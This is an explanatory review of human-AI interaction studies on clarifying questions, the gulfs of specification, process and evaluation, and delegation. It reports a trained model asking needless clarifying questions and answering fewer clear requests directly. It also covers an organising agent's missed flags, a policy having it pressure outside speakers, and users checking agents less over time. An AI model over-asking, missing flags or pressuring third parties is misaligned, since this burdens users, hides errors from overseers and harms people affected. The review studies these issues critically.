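In the same study, 201 people wrote a document with help from one of three assistants: the original model, the model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the model that was only instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating them. Training therefore seems to teach a model something about which questions to ask that an instruction doesn't. However,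 participants rated their own documents, so we don't know whether other readers would have preferred those written with the trained model.

The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. At these rates, the trained model is more often right about whether to ask only if more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous.

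### Which questions are worth asking

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, rewarded a model directly for finding out what a request had left out. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details, and had a language model write a short request from the rest. The model in training then questioned a simulated user, who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. At the end, it wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was

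(hidden details in the final description) / (all hidden details).

The training improved the model's questions but not its ability to guess hidden details without asking. When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 28% of them before training and 78% after. When it could ask nothing, it recovered about 14% both before and after.

Seventy-six people then tried both versions. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system generated a picture only at the end. The similarity measure in the table compares numerical summaries of two images, and identical images score 1.

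| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The pictures moved closer to the photographs after fewer questions and in less time, though participants read and wrote more words. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had said enough. They may also have stopped because the longer questions were more tiring. The gain in similarity was nearly twice as large, but both gains were small. The researchers acknowledge that a higher similarity score doesn't show that people liked the picture more.

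Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. They still left out details that a good question could recover. Someone designing a poster from scratch has no photograph to consult and might guess when asked the same questions.

The study with people didn't test whether the model would stop asking questions at the right time, because the model asked one every turn until the participant ended the round. In the simulations, when the trained models could choose when to stop, they stopped too early, and the share of hidden details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

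Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained an agent to make that choice. Their example is an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. A question about the user's favourite airline would reveal a real preference but wouldn't help the agent choose. A question about when the user has to arrive would. To measure the difference, they started several times from the same point in a conversation and compared

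value of a question = average result after asking it − average result after letting the agent carry on.

An agent that continues working may still ask its own questions, so a question gets credit only for the value it adds beyond that. A small additional model learns to predict this added value, and the system asks only when the prediction is above zero.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B in ten settings, and the method had the highest average score in all of them. On a travel-planning task, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for the next-best method and 27% for the untrained model. In five of the ten settings, though, its lead was smaller than the ordinary variation between its own runs. All the users were simulated, which the method requires because it replays the same moment in a conversation.

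Two of their findings suggest that stronger models alone won't close the gaps. On AskMind, a set of requests with missing information, the trained agent gave the right answer in 48% of tasks but cleared up every missing point in only 35%. Moving from a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to one with 8 billion raised the share of right answers, but not the share of tasks in which the agent cleared up every missing point. These are small models, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones. The value of asking a question also changed as the agent improved. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the model that predicts this value, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. A product team that has tuned when its agent asks questions may therefore have to retune it after every model update.

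### Can the gulfs close completely?

Norman thought good design could deal with his gulfs. Terry and colleagues are less optimistic about theirs. They say that for sufficiently advanced systems, fully closing any of the three may be theoretically impossible. They give a different reason for each, and some are stronger than others.

To specify a task, a user needs to know whether the system can do it. Someone who wants a TODO app doesn't need a list of everything else the system can do. Such a list seems impossible to complete for a very general system, which has too many uses and may have abilities that surprise even its developers. Terry and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that warns the user it can't write in a language it hasn't learned. Such a warning closes the gap well enough for the task, provided the system recognises its limits. Models often don't, as Richter and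 Papadakis found when ten programs for the same request agreed on the same wrong interpretation. Better models could recognise their limits more often, even if nobody completes the list.

Process is hard to align because experts can't yet read how a neural network reaches its output. Terry and colleagues mention a single-layer network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Even that network took researchers considerable effort to explain. This is a limit of current science and doesn't show that the problem is impossible in theory. It also needn't stop people from controlling the system. For example, a traveller who doesn't want sponsored results to influence a hotel recommendation could have software remove them before the page reaches the agent. But the traveller has to think of sponsored results first, so reading the network would still help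 with influences that nobody has thought of.

The most persuasive argument is the one about evaluation, that a system's work may go beyond what its user understands. How far it applies depends on the task, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A path drawn through a large maze is easy to check, but a treatment plan whose effects appear years later is not. Terry and colleagues discuss a proposal by Leike and colleagues to train AI helpers that each assess part of the work. A person judging a novel, for instance, could read summaries of how each character develops. That makes the job manageable, but the person has to trust the summaries, which can omit a scene that contradicts the rest of the book.

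For most purposes, the gap only has to be small enough that the remaining mistakes are tolerable, and better models help by making mistakes rarer. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 20% to 2%, the same checking effort prevents a tenth as much harm, so users can reasonably check less. But people don't keep delegating the same jobs. If they give the better model work where a mistake does ten times as much harm, checking is as valuable as it was before. It may also be harder, since bigger jobs produce more to read.

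Interaction design therefore still matters as models improve. The models in all three training studies improved largely by asking people for information, so someone still has to decide how often they may interrupt and what an answer commits the user to. Training also can't give an agent permission to spend the user's money.

### How one exception becomes the rule

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that alignment research often treats the task as static and one-way, with people supplying fixed goals and developers making the AI fit them. In what they call "bidirectional" alignment, people also learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. They include people who never use a system but are affected by it. Terry and colleagues use "bidirectional" more narrowly, for a system that teaches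 its user what it can do.

In SPEAR, Long and Chilton turn this idea into two stages that follow specification, process and evaluation. In *adaptation*, the agent changes to suit the user. In *recalibration*, the user's trust, expectations and habits change in response to the agent.

Adaptation can go wrong when a temporary choice becomes routine, as with the personal card. In another example from the same paper, a traveller in New York prefers to fly from LaGuardia, the closer airport, but while planning one trip she tells her agent that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent stores this as a preference, and she accepts JFK flights on later trips until they are the default. If a shorter journey to the airport later matters more to her, the agent may not find out, because once it stops showing her the more expensive LaGuardia flights, it can no longer learn from her choices that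 she would have taken one.

Long and Chilton propose that the agent ask whether to keep the trade-off for future trips, or say clearly that it applies only to this one. *SPEAR* is a position paper without data, so it doesn't show how often defaults like this form.

Recalibration can also go wrong. After several good bookings, the traveller may start reading only the agent's summary instead of the full itinerary, or assume that it remembers preferences it never saved. In both cases, she has adapted to the agent, but her idea of what it does has become less accurate. Long and Chilton therefore don't count greater trust, less checking or broader delegation as improvements in themselves.

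### Two days of organising a seminar

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built an agent that learns an organiser's preferences while it invites speakers to a seminar series. It stores what it learns in three forms that the organiser can read and edit:

- policies, which are rules in plain language, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails
- templates, which carry the organiser's corrections over to later emails
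- stop hooks, which make the agent pause and ask when no policy covers a situation

The organiser can rehearse first, with language models playing the speakers and each simulated day taking a minute or two. In the paper's walkthrough, a professor asks to speak over Zoom. No policy covers Zoom, so the agent stops, and the organiser types that Zoom is allowed. The agent adds this as a rule and, when the next speaker asks, agrees without involving the organiser.

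That saves work, but it also turns an exception into a default, when the organiser may have meant only to make an allowance for one busy professor. The organiser can at least find the written rule, whereas the airport preference might show up only in the flights the agent proposes.

Ten daily users of generative AI tried the system in simulation on two consecutive days. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how comfortable they were handing over different parts of the work.

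| Comfort with letting the agent ... | Before the first session | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and keep track of the work | about 5 | about 6.5 |
| Draft emails | about 5.7 | about 6.8 |
| Draft and send emails unasked | about 3 | about 4.3 |

Participants also said they relied on the system more after the second session than after the first (5.75 compared with 4.90). The exception was their comfort with letting the agent email speakers for clarification without being asked, which didn't change significantly. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the policies. Keeping control of these emails is sensible, because the agent has to notice that something is unclear and work out what to ask, and models were unreliable at both in the experiments on clarifying questions.

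### Why comfort can grow when accuracy doesn't

Long and colleagues didn't measure whether participants became better at spotting the agent's mistakes, or whether the agent made fewer over the two days. Some of the comfort was probably justified, because the drafts began to match people's style and needed fewer edits. But participants also began to check less. One planned to stop reading replies one by one on the second day and look only at the communication history. Another skimmed most of the interface and trusted the agent to flag anything it couldn't handle.

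That trust depends on how well the flags work. In a separate test with 100 messages, the system judged correctly in 93% of cases whether existing policies covered a message or the organiser needed to see it. The 7% it got wrong include both needless and missed flags, which the figure doesn't separate. A needless flag wastes only a moment, but a missed one is serious if the organiser has stopped reading the messages.

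Checking less can make an agent look more reliable. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of every 100 bookings contain a fault. A user who reads each itinerary notices five of the faults. After a few months, the same user reads only the summaries and notices two. The agent is no more accurate than before, but it seems more than twice as reliable to the user, which seems to justify checking even less.

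People may also keep using a system whose mistakes they have noticed. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a 2026 paper on chatbot users, reports that participants weighed how using a chatbot made them feel against its inaccuracies. Their sense of being able to do more influenced their further use more than the errors did. Feeling able to do more can be a good reason to continue, but a loyal user base therefore doesn't show that a system is accurate.

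Recording what people delegate to an AI may be more useful than recording how much they trust it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants repeatedly saw an AI answer questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and chose whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but keep control, or delegate fully. The choices revealed differences in oversight that the trust ratings only partly captured. However, the choices were about a hypothetical next task, and people can delegate too much as easily as they can trust too much.

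Longer field studies are scarce. Long and colleagues had two organisers use DoubleAgents for three real events, over 4, 7 and 12 days, with real emails to real speakers. Each organiser first rehearsed for at least two hours and kept the right to approve every action. What they taught the agent in rehearsal worked for predictable situations, but other situations came up during the real events, so they had to keep adjusting its policies and tone. One went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex". Both found the system useful. Because there were only two users and both approved everything, the deployments can't show what happens when an experienced user stops reviewing the agent's actions. Records covering more use come from software development, where experienced users more often let an agent act without approval, but these records don't directly measure whether the work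 improved.

### When several people share one system

Terry and colleagues imagine a design team writing a specification together with an AI. One member could collect everyone's wishes and pass them to the AI, or the AI could help the team reach agreement as they work. The AI could then explain the result to each person in a way that suits their expertise. Terry and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from building a model that reflects the moral values of different people and cultures, though they expect such a model to make shared interfaces easier to design.

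Stored preferences also matter more when people share a system. If one member of a household tells the family's TODO app to hide completed tasks, the others may lose the only record of who did what. An agent that learns from corrections has to identify who made each correction and whom it should affect. Some of the people affected may not be users. Under one policy in the DoubleAgents walkthrough, the agent shouldn't be shy about asking speakers for more dates, because they will probably reply more if it begs. The speakers who receive these emails can't edit that policy as the organiser can.
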